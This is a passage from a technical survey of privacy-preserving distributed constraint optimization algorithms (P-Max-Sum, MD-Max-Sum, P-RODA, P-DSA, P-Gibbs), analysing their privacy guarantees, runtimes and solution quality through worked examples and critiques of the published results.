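Because solutions can get worse in later rounds, Tassa and colleagues added a version that keeps the best one found so far. The agents have to compute the total cost after every round. In the simple form, each agent tells its current value to the neighbours that come after it in a fixed order, which gives up some decision privacy. To avoid this, every pair of agents, including those without a constraint between them, must send new tables in every round. Tassa and colleagues also adapted variants of Max-Sum that work better on graphs with cycles. One first removes constraints until the graph is a tree, and can then bound how far its solution is from the optimum. Another replaces most of the minimisations with a protocol whose work grows with d instead of d².

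### Longer keys

Paillier encryption is safe only as long as nobody can factor the modulus in the public key. Researchers first factored a general 512-bit modulus in 1999, and by 2020 they had reached 829 bits. Current guidance recommends at least 2,048 bits. In 2017 Tassa and colleagues considered moduli of at most 1,024 bits.

In P-Max-Sum, a short key undoes the protection of the shares because Ben already holds one half of each number, and Cho's half, which Ben must not read, passes through him in encrypted form. If Ben factors the modulus of just the key for his variable, he can read all the messages around that variable. He can also store the ciphertexts and factor the modulus years later.

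Encrypting a number means raising another number to a power as long as the key, modulo a number twice as long as the key. Doubling the key length doubles the number of multiplications and makes each take about four times as long, so the runtime grows roughly eightfold. Going from 512 to 2,048 bits therefore increases it about 64-fold. At 3,072 bits, the runtime would be about 216 times that at 512 bits, and the sparse random problem in the table would take almost five hours. Faster processors and multiplication methods would reduce these times, as would preparing the random part of each encryption while the agents are idle. By these rough estimates, a group using the longer keys would have to run P-Max-Sum overnight rather than just before a meeting.

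### Handing the problem to mediators

MD-Max-Sum, by Kogan and colleagues, avoids both the keys and the problem of colluding neighbours. The agents hand their constraints to several outside servers, called mediators, and take no part in the computation until the end.

First, one agent from each pair uses Shamir's scheme to share every entry of the pair's cost table among the mediators. If there are five mediators, any three can combine their shares to recover an entry, but two learn nothing about it. To hide the constraint graph, pairs without a constraint do the same with a table of zeros, as Ann and Cho would in the example. By the third round, Ann receives (3, 3) from this phantom constraint, which raises her sums from (8, 5) to (11, 8) and leaves her choice unchanged. Kogan and colleagues prove that phantom constraints only add the same amount to all of an agent's sums, so the solution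 is the same as in plain Max-Sum.

The mediators then run the rounds on the shares. Each can add costs alone. To find the lower of two numbers a and b, they jointly compute shares of a bit that is 1 if a is less than b and 0 otherwise, with the comparison method that PC-SyncBB also uses. The minimum is

b + bit · (a − b).

The mediators find the lower of two numbers x and y by computing y + b · (x − y), where b is 1 if x is lower and 0 otherwise. For 5 and 13, this gives 13 + 1 · (−8) = 5, and no mediator learns which number was lower. On graphs with cycles, the sums in the messages can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. With costs up to 100, ten neighbours and 50 rounds, they can reach 86 bits, which fits into a 512-bit modulus but not into the mediators' 31-bit one. So every few rounds the mediators subtract each message's lowest entry from all its entries.

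At the end, each agent collects shares of its own sums from three mediators, reconstructs the sums and picks the lowest. This reveals slightly more than the answer. Ann sees 11 and 8, and from the gap of 3 she can infer that the part of the problem she can't see favours Ben's option 1 by at least 4. From her choice alone she could have inferred only a margin of at least 1. The mediators could prevent this by finding the lowest entry themselves and giving her only its position.

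The privacy guarantee requires that fewer than half of the mediators collude, but it holds however many agents collude with each other. The mediators perform the same steps whatever the tables contain, which avoids the timing leak of an encrypted search. There is no agent privacy, because everyone knows how many agents there are and the agents have to agree on the mediators. The 2022 conference version, *Privacy Preserving DCOP Solving by Mediation*, still claimed partial agent privacy. Its mediators also learned the order of the numbers they compared, which the 2023 version corrects.

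### Five mediators or thirteen

Computing the minima takes nearly all the time. With n agents, d options per agent, K rounds and all phantom constraints in place, the mediators compute about n(n − 1) · d(d − 1) · K minima. Kogan and colleagues timed a single minimum on Amazon servers on a local network, with one machine per mediator. The last column multiplies their times by 110,400, the number of minima that 24 agents with five options each need in ten rounds.

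| Mediators | Colluders it withstands | Time per minimum | 24 agents, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 ms | 8 minutes |
| 7 | 3 | 6.9 ms | 13 minutes |
| 9 | 4 | 13.2 ms | 24 minutes |
| 11 | 5 | 17.2 ms | 32 minutes |
| 13 | 6 | 19.3 ms | 36 minutes |

The agents can save time by adding only some of the phantom constraints, but the mediators then learn that any pair without a table has no constraint. The savings are large in sparse graphs, because most of the tables would be phantoms.

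Kogan and colleagues compared the algorithms in simulations with five mediators, ten rounds and a 30-minute limit. On random problems with five options, PC-SyncBB handled up to 11 agents at a density of 0.3 and 9 at a density of 0.7. With up to seven agents, it kept up with MD-Max-Sum and even P-Max-Sum. In colouring with three colours at a density of 0.4, PC-SyncBB reached 19 agents. MD-Max-Sum reached 75 with the graph fully hidden and 105, the largest size tested, without phantom constraints. In meeting scheduling, PC-SyncBB handled up to nine meetings, while MD-Max-Sum without phantom constraints handled 23. One reason is that comparisons in PC-SyncBB get slower as the number of agents grows, whereas the time for a mediated comparison depends only on the number of mediators.

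Unlike PC-SyncBB, however, MD-Max-Sum is not guaranteed to find the optimum. In tests with 11 agents, its solutions improved sharply over the first ten rounds and then fluctuated in quality.

P-Max-Sum was faster than MD-Max-Sum throughout, which Kogan and colleagues attribute to MD-Max-Sum's security against collusion. P-Max-Sum's advantage probably depends on short keys. For 24 agents who all share constraints, with five options and ten rounds, the earlier formula gives P-Max-Sum at most 37 seconds with 512-bit keys but about 39 minutes with 2,048-bit keys, while MD-Max-Sum takes 8 minutes with five mediators. The timings come from different machines, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. Goldklang and colleagues later reported that their private local search scales much further than P-Max-Sum and finds better solutions.

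### Is this just a central solver again?

MD-Max-Sum sends every table to outsiders, which distribution was meant to avoid. Kogan and colleagues would reply that no minority of the mediators learns anything about the tables, the messages or the solution. The method only needs most of the mediators to be honest, while a central solver would have to be honest itself. P-Max-Sum also needs an outsider for agent privacy, a single coordinator that sees the whole constraint graph.

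The mediators have practical advantages too. They can do the computation for agents that may be unable to run a protocol among themselves, such as sensors with small batteries or people who have requested time on the same satellite without knowing of each other. If an agent goes offline after sharing its tables, the others still get an answer. The agents can also plan for a mediator failing by lowering the number of shares needed to restore an entry. With five mediators and two shares needed, the computation survives two failures, but any two mediators who collude can read everything.

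The reply depends on the mediators being independent. Five servers rented from one company are in effect one party, and the timing experiments ran in a single Amazon data centre. Independent operators would probably be further apart, and each minimum takes 16 rounds of communication, so a delay of 20 milliseconds per round would add about a third of a second to the 4.5 milliseconds, unless the mediators process many minima at once. Kogan and colleagues leave the choice of mediators to the agents and point to published methods for rating how trustworthy cloud providers are.

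Collusion would also be worse than in P-Max-Sum, where two colluding agents learn about the agents around them. Three colluding mediators out of five can reconstruct every table of every agent. The agents could not detect this, because the mediators only need to pool the shares they already hold.

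## Secret-shared local search for up to a hundred agents

Private versions of Max-Sum are slow because they compute so many minima. For 24 agents with five options each, the mediators in MD-Max-Sum make 11,040 comparisons per round if phantom constraints hide the whole graph. In local search, each agent holds one value at a time and looks for a better one, so the same 24 agents need at most 96 comparisons per round, four each.

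The simplest local search for DCOPs is the distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA). Every agent starts with a random value. In each round, the agents send their current values to their neighbours. Each agent then switches, with a fixed probability p, to its best reply, the value with the lowest cost given its neighbours' values. After a set number of rounds, the agents' current values are the solution. DSAU, described earlier, adds privacy prices to this rule.

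### Dead ends and loops

Suppose Ann has 1, Ben has 2 and Cho has 1. The total cost is 1 + 7 = 8. If Ann switches, it rises to 13, and if Ben or Cho switches, it rises to 9. No single switch lowers the cost, so DSA never leaves this local minimum, although the best assignment costs 5. To get out, Ann and Ben would have to switch at the same time, which would lower the cost to 6, and then Cho could switch to reach 5.

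The random choice of who moves solves a different problem. Suppose that all three hold 1, at a cost of 9. The best reply of each is 2, and the outcome depends on who moves:

| Who moves | Ann, Ben, Cho afterwards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 1, 1 | 9 |
| Ann | 2, 1, 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 1 | 8 |
| Cho | 1, 1, 2 | 8 |
| Ann and Cho | 2, 1, 2 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben | 2, 2, 1 | 13 |
| Ben and Cho | 1, 2, 2 | 9 |
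| All three | 2, 2, 2 | 14 |

If everyone always moves, the group goes from the 9 to the 14, where everyone's best reply is 1, and back again forever. Four of the eight starting points lead into this loop. If each person moves with probability 0.8, the loop always breaks eventually. From a random start, the group reaches the optimum about 72 per cent of the time and gets stuck at 8 about 28 per cent.

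Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2005), in *Distributed stochastic search and distributed breakout*, found a similar effect in much larger problems from sensor-network scheduling. DSA's solutions suddenly got much worse when the number of agents moving at once passed a critical level. Below that level, DSA's solutions were at least as good as those of distributed breakout, and it sent far fewer messages.

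### Groups that move together

An algorithm can avoid some dead ends by letting several agents change at once. *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2025) presents an unprotected algorithm that always ends in a solution no pair of agents can improve. It would not stop at the dead end at 8, because Ann and Ben can improve that solution together.

*Privacy preserving region optimal algorithms for symmetric and asymmetric DCOPs* (Grinshpoun, Tassa and colleagues, 2019) introduces P-RODA, a private version of a family of region-optimal algorithms. In each round, every agent picks a small group of agents near it in the constraint graph. The group finds its lowest-cost combination of values, given the current values of the neighbours outside it. Neighbouring groups then compare how much each would reduce its cost, and a group changes its values only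 if its reduction would be larger than those of all its neighbours.

To find the lowest-cost combination, each member of the group encrypts a table of its costs, with one entry per combination, so that only one member, the mediator, can decrypt it. Another member adds up the encrypted tables, adds the same random number to every entry, shuffles the entries and sends them to the mediator, which decrypts them and reports which is lowest. The members hold the group's saving only as two random shares, but when two groups compare their savings, one agent learns the difference.

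The shuffle can fail to hide the costs if the mediator knows part of the table. Suppose Ann and Ben form a group while Cho's value stays at 1. The totals are 9 and 6 for Ben's option 1, and 8 and 13 for his option 2. Ann, as mediator, sees these four numbers in random order, all shifted by the same unknown amount. But she knows from her own constraint that two of them must differ by 3 and the other two by 5, and only one pairing fits. She can then work out that the costs she can't see are 3 higher when Ben picks option 2. Grinshpoun and colleagues claim constraint privacy for P-RODA on the grounds that the mediator can't match entries to combinations, although Ann does so here.

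P-RODA gives only partial decision privacy, because members of a group that wins in the last round learn each other's final values. Agents also tell their neighbours their current values at the start of every round, so once the search settles, neighbours can guess the other final values. P-RODA has no agent or topology privacy, since each mediator must know the graph around it. The algorithm also assumes that nobody colludes.

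The tables grow exponentially with group size. With five options, ten other agents within range, 2 milliseconds per encryption and 3 per decryption, an agent needs up to 3 seconds per round for groups of three and up to 72 seconds for groups of five. Grinshpoun and colleagues tested P-RODA in a simulator with 24 agents, five options and a five-minute limit, averaging results over 50 problems per setting. At densities from 0.2 to 0.9, groups of three completed 41 to 43 rounds and groups of five only 4 or 5. Larger groups made more progress per round, but groups of three usually found better solutions because they completed more rounds. P-RODA with groups of three also beat P-Max-Sum in every setting.

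### One private round for Ben

P-DSA, by Goldklang and colleagues, is a private version of DSA. Each agent decides on its own move rather than as part of a group, and several agents may move in the same round. P-DSA uses Shamir's secret sharing and no encryption keys. All the agents hold shares of every number, and about half of them, such as any two in a group of three, can combine their shares to restore it.

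Agents who share no constraint, such as Ann and Cho, make up a table of zeros, like the phantom constraints in MD-Max-Sum. Let all three hold 1 again. In plain DSA, Ann would tell Ben her value. In P-DSA, she instead shares the costs that her value would cause for each of Ben's options, which are 5 if he picks 1 and 1 if he picks 2. Cho does the same with 4 and 7. With arithmetic modulo 29, the shares might look like this:

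| Secret number | Ann's share | Ben's share | Cho's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann–Ben cost if Ben picks 1: 5 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Ben–Cho cost if Ben picks 1: 4 | 13 | 22 | 2 |
| **Total if Ben picks 1: 9** | 24 | 10 | 25 |
| Ann–Ben cost if Ben picks 2: 1 | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| Ben–Cho cost if Ben picks 2: 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| **Total if Ben picks 2: 8** | 2 | 25 | 19 |

Each person adds up the shares in their own column, which takes no messages. Together they now hold the totals 9 and 8, but nobody has seen either. This step needs only addition because Ann knows her own value and can pick the right row of her table before she shares it. If the table and her value were both secret, the agents would need joint multiplications to find the row.

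Next, the agents find the lower total with essentially the same formula as the mediators in MD-Max-Sum,

min(x, y) = x + [y < x] · (y − x),

where the bracket is 1 if y is lower and 0 if not. Here x is 9 and y is 8, so the minimum is 9 + 1 · (8 − 9) = 8. A second formula of the same form keeps track of which option the minimum belongs to:

position = 1 + [y < x] · (2 − 1) = 2.

If Ben had a third option, the agents would compare its total with the 8 they already hold as shares, then compare the smaller of the two with the next option's total, and so on. Ten options take nine comparisons. In the last one, the agents don't have to compute the minimum itself, because Ben needs only its position.

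At the end they hold shares of the position, say 14 for Ann, 26 for Ben and 9 for Cho. Ann sends hers to Ben. The two shares differ by 12, so the secret is 14 − 12 = 2, and Ben switches to option 2. Neither Ann nor Cho learns which option he chose.

If Ann and Cho also move in this round, they both get 2 as well, because their best replies are to Ben's old value. The group's cost is then 14, as it would be in plain DSA.

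### Ten to a hundred agents

Goldklang and colleagues compared P-DSA with P-Max-Sum, which used 512-bit keys. They ran both in a simulator on one desktop computer (Intel i5-10400), using 20 random problems per setting, and recorded the cost of the solution after one, two and three minutes. In the main test, each agent had ten options, 40 per cent of the pairs of agents shared a constraint, and each entry in a cost table was a random number from 0 to 10. The table gives the average costs after three minutes, and its second column gives the expected cost if every agent picks an option at random.

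| Agents | Random values | P-DSA | P-Max-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 27 | 59 |
| 30 | 870 | 494 | 763 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 1,822 | 2,299 |
| 70 | 4,830 | 4,112 | no round finished |
| 100 | 9,900 | 9,087 | no round finished |

P-DSA beat random values at every size, but its lead shrank from 70 per cent with ten agents to 8 per cent with 100. The time limit explains most of this. With 100 agents, P-DSA couldn't finish a round within two minutes, so the three-minute result comes from a single round. With 70 or 80 agents there was time for at most two rounds.

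Goldklang and colleagues repeated the test on scale-free graphs, in which a few agents have many neighbours. The table shows the largest number of agents, in steps of ten, for which each algorithm finished at least one round:

| Time limit | P-DSA, random graphs | P-Max-Sum, random graphs | P-DSA, scale-free | P-Max-Sum, scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 80 | 40 | 80 | 30 |
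| 3 minutes | 100 | 50 | 90 | 30 |

P-DSA does the same work on every graph, because it fills in missing constraints with tables of zeros. It probably failed at 100 agents on scale-free graphs only because a round takes close to three minutes at that size.

The costs reported for the scale-free graphs can't be right for the graphs described. With 30 agents, such a graph has 110 constraints that cost at most 10 each, so no solution can cost more than 1,100. The paper reports 1,325 for P-DSA and 1,671 for P-Max-Sum.

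With 30 agents on random graphs, the cost of P-DSA's solution after three minutes rose from 494 with ten options to 550 with 25, even though more options should allow lower-cost solutions. The agents must compare more totals in each round, so they complete fewer rounds. P-Max-Sum couldn't finish a round with 25 options. Denser graphs slow down P-Max-Sum but not P-DSA. Longer keys would put P-Max-Sum further behind P-DSA, which uses no keys.

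Goldklang and colleagues say that earlier studies of private DCOP algorithms, apart from one that relies on random noise, tested at most 24 agents. But MD-Max-Sum had already handled 105 agents in 2023, though it had fewer options, took longer and did not protect the constraint graph. It would have been a more informative comparison than P-Max-Sum because, like their algorithm, it withstands collusion.

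On a real network, a hundred computers would share the work that one desktop did in the simulator, but the agents would have to wait for each other's messages. Nine comparisons in a row might take around 150 exchanges, if each comparison needs about as many as in MD-Max-Sum. At 20 milliseconds per exchange, that adds about three seconds per round, which matters little if the rounds take minutes. The volume of data also grows quickly. With 100 agents and ten options, each agent sends about 98,000 shares per round before the comparisons start.

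### Lost time and lost quality

The cryptography in P-DSA doesn't change the outcome of any step, so with the same random choices it goes through the same assignments as plain DSA and gets stuck in the same local minima. Given enough time, any gap between its solution and the optimum therefore comes from local search. With ten agents, the average solution cost was 27 after one minute and still 27 after three, so the search had probably settled.

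When time is short, the slower rounds lower the quality, because P-DSA has to stop after fewer rounds than DSA would. How many fewer is unclear, because Goldklang and colleagues left out their runtime comparison with plain DSA for lack of space. They intended to include it in a full version, but in August 2026 Tassa's publication list at the Open University of Israel still had only the conference paper. Unprotected local search can run for much longer. In *GDBA Revisited*, Deng, Wang and An (2025) ran DSA and its rivals for 1,000 rounds on problems with 120 agents and ten options.

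Their paper also shows how much the search itself can be improved. When no agent in a neighbourhood can improve, their algorithm, DGLS, adds temporary penalties to constraints whose current cost is high within their own range. In the dead end at 8, the Ann–Ben constraint is already at its lowest cost, so it gets no penalty. The Ben–Cho constraint costs 7 on a scale from 3 to 8, so Ben and Cho each penalise it with a probability of 0.8. In one variant, the penalty doubles its cost to 14. Ben's total cost would then be 15 if he stayed at option 2 and 9 if he switched to 1. If he switches, Ann and Cho both move to 2 in the next round, and the group reaches the optimum.

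DGLS beat all the other local search methods that Deng and colleagues tested, including DSA. Its solutions were about as good as those of a strong Max-Sum variant on random problems, and their costs were 5 to 9 per cent lower in meeting scheduling and 61 to 66 per cent lower in graph colouring. A private version would also have to hide the penalties, since they reveal which constraints have high costs. Goldklang and colleagues plan a more modest step, a private version of MGM, in which neighbours compete for the right to change value instead of each deciding at random whether to do so.

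### What Ann learns from her own moves

P-DSA has no agent privacy, because all the agents need to know each other. Every pair needs a direct connection, even if the two have nothing to decide together. The agents also need to know how many options everyone has.

Topology, constraint and decision privacy depend on an honest majority. With 100 agents, 49 who collude learn nothing from their shares, but 50 can reconstruct every secret-shared number. In a group of three, any two can do so. This is still better protection than that of P-Max-Sum and P-RODA, which assume that no agents collude.

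Even without colluding, agents can learn about their neighbours' values from the sequence of their own. For example, if Ben is Ann's only neighbour, and her best reply is 2 when he has 1 and 1 when he has 2, then each time she changes her value she can infer the value he held at the start of that round, although he never sent it to her.

She can then draw conclusions about the costs on his other side. Say she gets 2 in the first round and 1 in the second. She knows that Ben switched from 1 to 2 in the first round, while she held 1. That switch lowers the cost of his constraint with her by 4, so it must have raised the costs she can't see by less than 4, or he would have stayed at 1. The true increase, with Cho at 1, is 3. If he later switches back while she holds 1, she learns that the increase can also be 4 or more, presumably because someone else has changed their value.

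The paper's proof that the shares and the joint protocols reveal nothing still holds, because Ann's inferences come only from the results that the protocol is supposed to give her. Goldklang and colleagues mention that P-DSA can also hide each agent's intermediate values from the agent itself, which would stop such inferences, but they omit the details.

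## Differentially private sampling

Cryptography can hide how agents reach an answer, but the answer itself still reveals something about their costs, and repeated answers reveal more. From one optimal answer, Ann could infer that the costs she can't see favour Ben's option 1 by at least 1. Suppose the group solves a similar problem every week, and Ann's costs change while the Ben–Cho costs stay the same. One week, her constraint with Ben favours his option 2 by 3 and he still ends up with option 1, so the hidden costs must favour option 1 by at least 3. Another week, her constraint favours option 2 by 5 and he switches, so the hidden costs favour option 1 by at most 5. After these three answers, Ann knows the true gap of 4 to within 1, even if the protocol leaked nothing beyond the answers.

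In *Differentially private multi-agent constraint optimization*, Damle, Triastcyn and colleagues (2024) object that existing private algorithms give no rigorous guarantee about what outcomes reveal. They want solution privacy, which limits what anyone who sees the full final assignment can infer from it about the agents' costs. It isn't among the four kinds of privacy that Léauté and Faltings defined. Damle and colleagues don't want to rely on decision privacy instead, because agents may share the values they are assigned and outsiders may see who turns up where.

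An algorithm that always returns the optimum can't offer solution privacy, so the agents have to make the answer partly random.

### Epsilon and delta

Suppose Ben asks Ann whether she is free on Tuesday. She tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A yes is then three times as likely if she is free as if she is busy. If Ben thought the chances were even before he asked, a yes raises his estimate that she is free to 75 per cent.

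Differential privacy generalises this. Let M be a random procedure that turns an agent's private costs into messages. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private in the local sense if, for any two cost tables F and F′ the agent might have and any set O of outputs,

Pr[M(F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(F′) ∈ O] + δ.

Ann's answer satisfies this with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. An observer who starts out undecided between two cost tables can end up at most 52 per cent confident in one of them if ε is 0.1, 73 per cent if ε is 1, and 99.3 per cent if ε is 5. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that reveal more than this.

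In the local form of differential privacy, each agent randomises its own messages before anyone else sees them. The more common form, which *Differentially Private Distributed Constrained Optimization* (2014) uses, starts from a database of everyone's data and hides only the difference between two adjacent databases, such as two that differ in one person's entry. The local form needs no trusted party to hold the database, but it requires more noise because any two cost tables must be hard to tell apart from the messages. In both forms, any procedure whose output depends on the data must be random.

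The guarantee still holds after any further computation on the messages. It also holds for every cost table, whereas VPS measures average loss, and it doesn't require people to put a value on their secrets. But privacy losses add up over repeated answers, which is a problem for any algorithm that runs for many rounds. If Ann answers the same question ten times with fresh randomness, her ε rises to 11, and Ben can take the majority of her answers as the true one.

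### Drawing values at random

Damle and colleagues start from Sequential Distributed Gibbs (SD-Gibbs), which already makes random choices. Nguyen, Yeoh and Lau introduced the first version in *Distributed Gibbs* (2013), and Nguyen, Yeoh and colleagues improved it in *Distributed Gibbs* (2019). SD-Gibbs is based on Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing from a complicated probability distribution one variable at a time. It gives an assignment x with total cost F(x) a probability proportional to e^(−F(x)), so the lowest-cost assignment is the most probable.

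The agents form a pseudo-tree, as in DPOP, and in each round they draw new values from the root downwards. An agent needs to know only its neighbours' current values:

Pr(option x) is proportional to e^(−cost of x given the neighbours' values).

In the dead end from the section on local search, Ann has 1, Ben has 2 and Cho has 1, at a total cost of 8. Ann's options cost 1 and 6, so she almost certainly stays. Ben's options cost 9 and 8, and he draws option 1 with probability 27 per cent. If he does, Cho's options cost 4 and 3, and Cho moves to 2 with probability 73 per cent. If Cho moves, the total is back to 8, but in the next round Ann's options cost 5 and 2. She moves to 2 with probability 95 per cent, which takes the group to the optimum of 5.

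No agent sees the total cost, so the agents report changes in it. In the first round, Cho's move lowered the cost by 1, so Cho sends −1 to Ben. Ben's move raised it by 1, so he sends the sum, 0, to Ann. Ann, the root, keeps a running total of the changes. Whenever the total reaches a new low, the agents store their current values as the best solution so far. Each agent's memory use grows only linearly with the number of agents, and Nguyen and colleagues solved problems on which an earlier sampling algorithm ran out of memory.

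Damle and colleagues identify two leaks. The draws reveal preferences because agents draw low-cost options more often. The reported changes, which the researchers call relative utilities, reveal more. Ann knows that Ben's move from 2 to 1 raised the cost of their shared constraint from 1 to 5. Ben reported a total change of 0, so the costs she can't see must have fallen by exactly 4. Three weeks of answers had only let her narrow that gap to between 3 and 5.

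*On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) shows that a Gibbs draw is by itself differentially private, with ε equal to twice the largest change the private data can make to the log probability. For an agent with ten neighbours and costs between 0 and 10 per constraint, ε is 2 × 100 = 200 per draw, which is effectively no protection.

### P-Gibbs

P-Gibbs, the private version by Damle and colleagues, flattens the probabilities before each draw. If P(d) is the probability that SD-Gibbs gives to option d, P-Gibbs draws d with a probability proportional to

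e^(P(d)/γ).

This is a soft-max function, and γ is its temperature. In the paper's example, SD-Gibbs strongly prefers the first of three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Gibbs | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| γ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| γ = 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| γ = 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

As γ grows, the draws approach uniform ones, which reveal nothing.

Damle and colleagues prove that any two agents' sampling probabilities for the same option differ by a factor of at most e^(2/γ). Every P(d) lies between 0 and 1, so the terms e^(P(d)/γ) of two agents differ by a factor of at most e^(1/γ). The sums by which the agents divide these terms also differ by at most that factor, and the product of the two factors is the bound. The bound contains no private data, so the agents can publish it. Its exponent is twice as large as it needs to be, because the sums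 could differ by the full factor only if P(d) were 1 for every option for one agent and 0 for every option for the other. Since each agent's values of P(d) add up to 1, the sampling probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/γ).

With γ = 20, a draw costs 2/20 = 0.1, and 50 rounds cost 5 by simple addition. P-Gibbs lowers this by subsampling. In each round, an agent draws a new value only with probability q and otherwise keeps its old one. With q = 0.1, it draws about five times in 50 rounds, which suggests a loss of around 0.5, or more if it happens to draw more often. Damle and colleagues' formula for T rounds is

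ε = [T · (λ + 1) · ln(1 − q + q · e^(2/γ)) + ln(1/δ)] / λ,

where λ can be any positive whole number. They set it to 100. With δ = 0.01, the result is 0.57 for q = 0.1 and 1.10 for q = 0.2. If every agent drew in every round, it would be 5.1.

The agents also disguise their reported changes. Each agent first clips its change, so anything above 25 counts as 25 and anything below −25 counts as −25. Any two clipped changes can differ by at most 50. The agent then adds a random number from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 50 times a noise parameter, σ. With σ = 25, the standard deviation is 1,250, so Ben might report his change of +1 as −830.

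P-Gibbs needs no honest majority, because each agent adds its own randomness before sending anything. It also needs no encryption, so it runs as fast as SD-Gibbs. With 100 agents and 25 options each, 50 rounds took about 300 seconds for graph colouring and 25 seconds for meeting scheduling.

### Quality under heavy noise

Damle and colleagues tested P-Gibbs on 20 random instances each of three problems, with ten runs per instance. The Ising problems, named after a physicist's model of magnets, had 10 to 19 agents on a grid with two options each. Graph colouring had 30 to 99 agents and 10 to 19 colours. Meeting scheduling had up to 74 agents and 30 to 99 slots. The agents ran 50 rounds with δ = 0.01. The last two columns follow from the settings:

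| Total ε | γ | q | σ | Most that one option's weight can exceed another's | Standard deviation of the noise per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.046 | ∞ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0% | 50,000 |
| 0.662 | 20 | 0.1 | 25 | 5% | 1,250 |
| 1.31 | 20 | 0.2 | 25 | 5% | 1,250 |
| 4.101 | 8 | 0.2 | 10 | 13% | 500 |
| 9.55 | 4 | 0.2 | 7 | 28% | 350 |

For ε below 1, P-Gibbs had a reported average quality above 0.75 for Ising problems, 0.8 for graph colouring and 0.92 for meeting scheduling, where 1 means as good as SD-Gibbs. Quality rose with ε. On smaller problems that DPOP could solve, P-Gibbs reached 50 to 75 per cent of the optimum. It found better solutions than Max-Sum on Ising problems and graph colouring.

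These figures are surprisingly high for so much noise. At ε = 0.046, the agents draw their values uniformly, and ε is above zero mainly because of the ln(1/δ) term. Even at ε = 9.55, the noise in each report is typically 14 times the largest change an agent can report. The root adds up these noisy reports from all agents, so it has little information for deciding which round was best.

The guarantees also have limits. A δ of 0.01 would allow a procedure that picks one person in a hundred at random and publishes all of that person's costs. If the group solves the same problem every week with ε = 0.662, the total ε after ten weeks is 6.6, so solution privacy also weakens with repetition, though at a known rate.

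### How good is a random assignment?

The 2024 article doesn't report how well a random assignment would do. If a random colouring costs 120 and SD-Gibbs finds one that costs 100, the random colouring has a quality of 100/120 = 0.83. A colouring that costs 114 has a quality of 0.88, although it closes only 30 per cent of the gap between 120 and 100.

A 2021 workshop version of the paper did include this baseline and measured quality as the share of the gap that an algorithm closes. P-Gibbs closed 97 per cent of the gap in meeting scheduling, but only 28 to 35 per cent in graph colouring with ε between 5 and 10. A variant that drew every value uniformly did about as well in graph colouring for the same ε, and slightly better in meeting scheduling, with 98 to 99 per cent.

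The conference version, also from 2021, dropped the baseline and used the plain ratio. By that measure, graph colouring scored 0.854 at ε = 0.045 and 0.907 at ε = 7.18. The problems were not identical, but most of the apparent quality in graph colouring is probably due to the choice of measure.

Meeting scheduling needs a different explanation, because there the private algorithms beat random assignment by a wide margin. Damle and colleagues suggest that SD-Gibbs, which they say assumes independent variables, does poorly on these problems and is therefore easy to match. That explains why the private variants come close to SD-Gibbs, but not how agents that ignore the costs when drawing their values produce a good schedule.

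### The value without noise

The explanation could be a second value that the agents also send, which Nguyen and colleagues added in 2019. Besides its random draw, each agent works out its best reply, the option with the lowest cost given the best replies its neighbours last sent. The root compares the assignment made up of best replies with the one made up of draws, and either can become the best solution so far.

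In the published pseudocode of P-Gibbs, each agent computes its best reply and sends it to all its neighbours in every round without adding noise. The privacy analysis covers the draws and the reported changes but not the best reply. If two cost tables lead to different best replies, the same message has probability 1 under one table and 0 under the other, so no finite ε can bound the privacy loss. Damle and colleagues, who proposed P-Gibbs, use the same argument to show that SD-Gibbs isn't private.

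Suppose Ann, Ben and Cho all start with 2. Ann's best reply is 1, which costs her 1 instead of 6. Ben's options then cost 5 + 3 = 8 and 1 + 8 = 9, so his best reply is 1, and he sends it to Ann. She knows that his option 2 costs 4 less than option 1 in the constraint they share. She therefore learns with certainty, in the first round and whatever γ and σ are, that the costs she can't see are at least 4 lower for option 1. In the second round, the best replies are 2 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 2 for Cho, which is the optimum. If the group adopts these values, nobody's final value contains any randomness, so solution privacy fails as well.

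Damle and colleagues' own measurements suggest that this happens in practice. In 40 runs with 30 agents and ten options per agent, they measured how far the distribution of each agent's final value was from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1. In meeting scheduling, the distance was 0.71 for SD-Gibbs and 0.623 for P-Gibbs at ε = 0.046. The draws are uniform at that setting, so the distance probably comes from the best replies, which would also explain the high quality of the schedules. In graph colouring, the distance fell from 0.553 to 0.253.

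The agents also report in every round how much the best replies would change the cost, whether or not they draw a new value. Subsampling therefore doesn't reduce the privacy loss from these reports, though the analysis assumes it does. With σ = 25, the usual formula for normally distributed noise gives an ε of about 0.9 for the 50 reports, which would raise the total from 0.662 to well above 1.

Removing the best replies would close both gaps, and the 2013 version of the algorithm had no best replies. Damle and colleagues don't report how good the solutions would be without them.

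### Why nothing can be forbidden

Differential privacy requires that every output be possible whatever an agent's costs are. If an appointment kept Ben from ever drawing option 2, then the first time he drew it, everyone would know that he had no such appointment. P-Gibbs therefore needs all agents to have the same list of options, and it can't handle hard constraints, which forbid some combinations. Its soft-max function gives every option a real chance. With γ = 20, an option to which SD-Gibbs gives a probability of 0 still has at least 95 per cent of the weight of the most probable option.

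Damle and colleagues say that infeasible solutions can't occur, because they consider only soft constraints, which assign costs. But many problems in this field, such as meeting scheduling, have rules that a solution must not break. Turning such a rule into a high cost makes every assignment formally acceptable, but people may still be given different places and times for the same meeting.

### Privacy within a region

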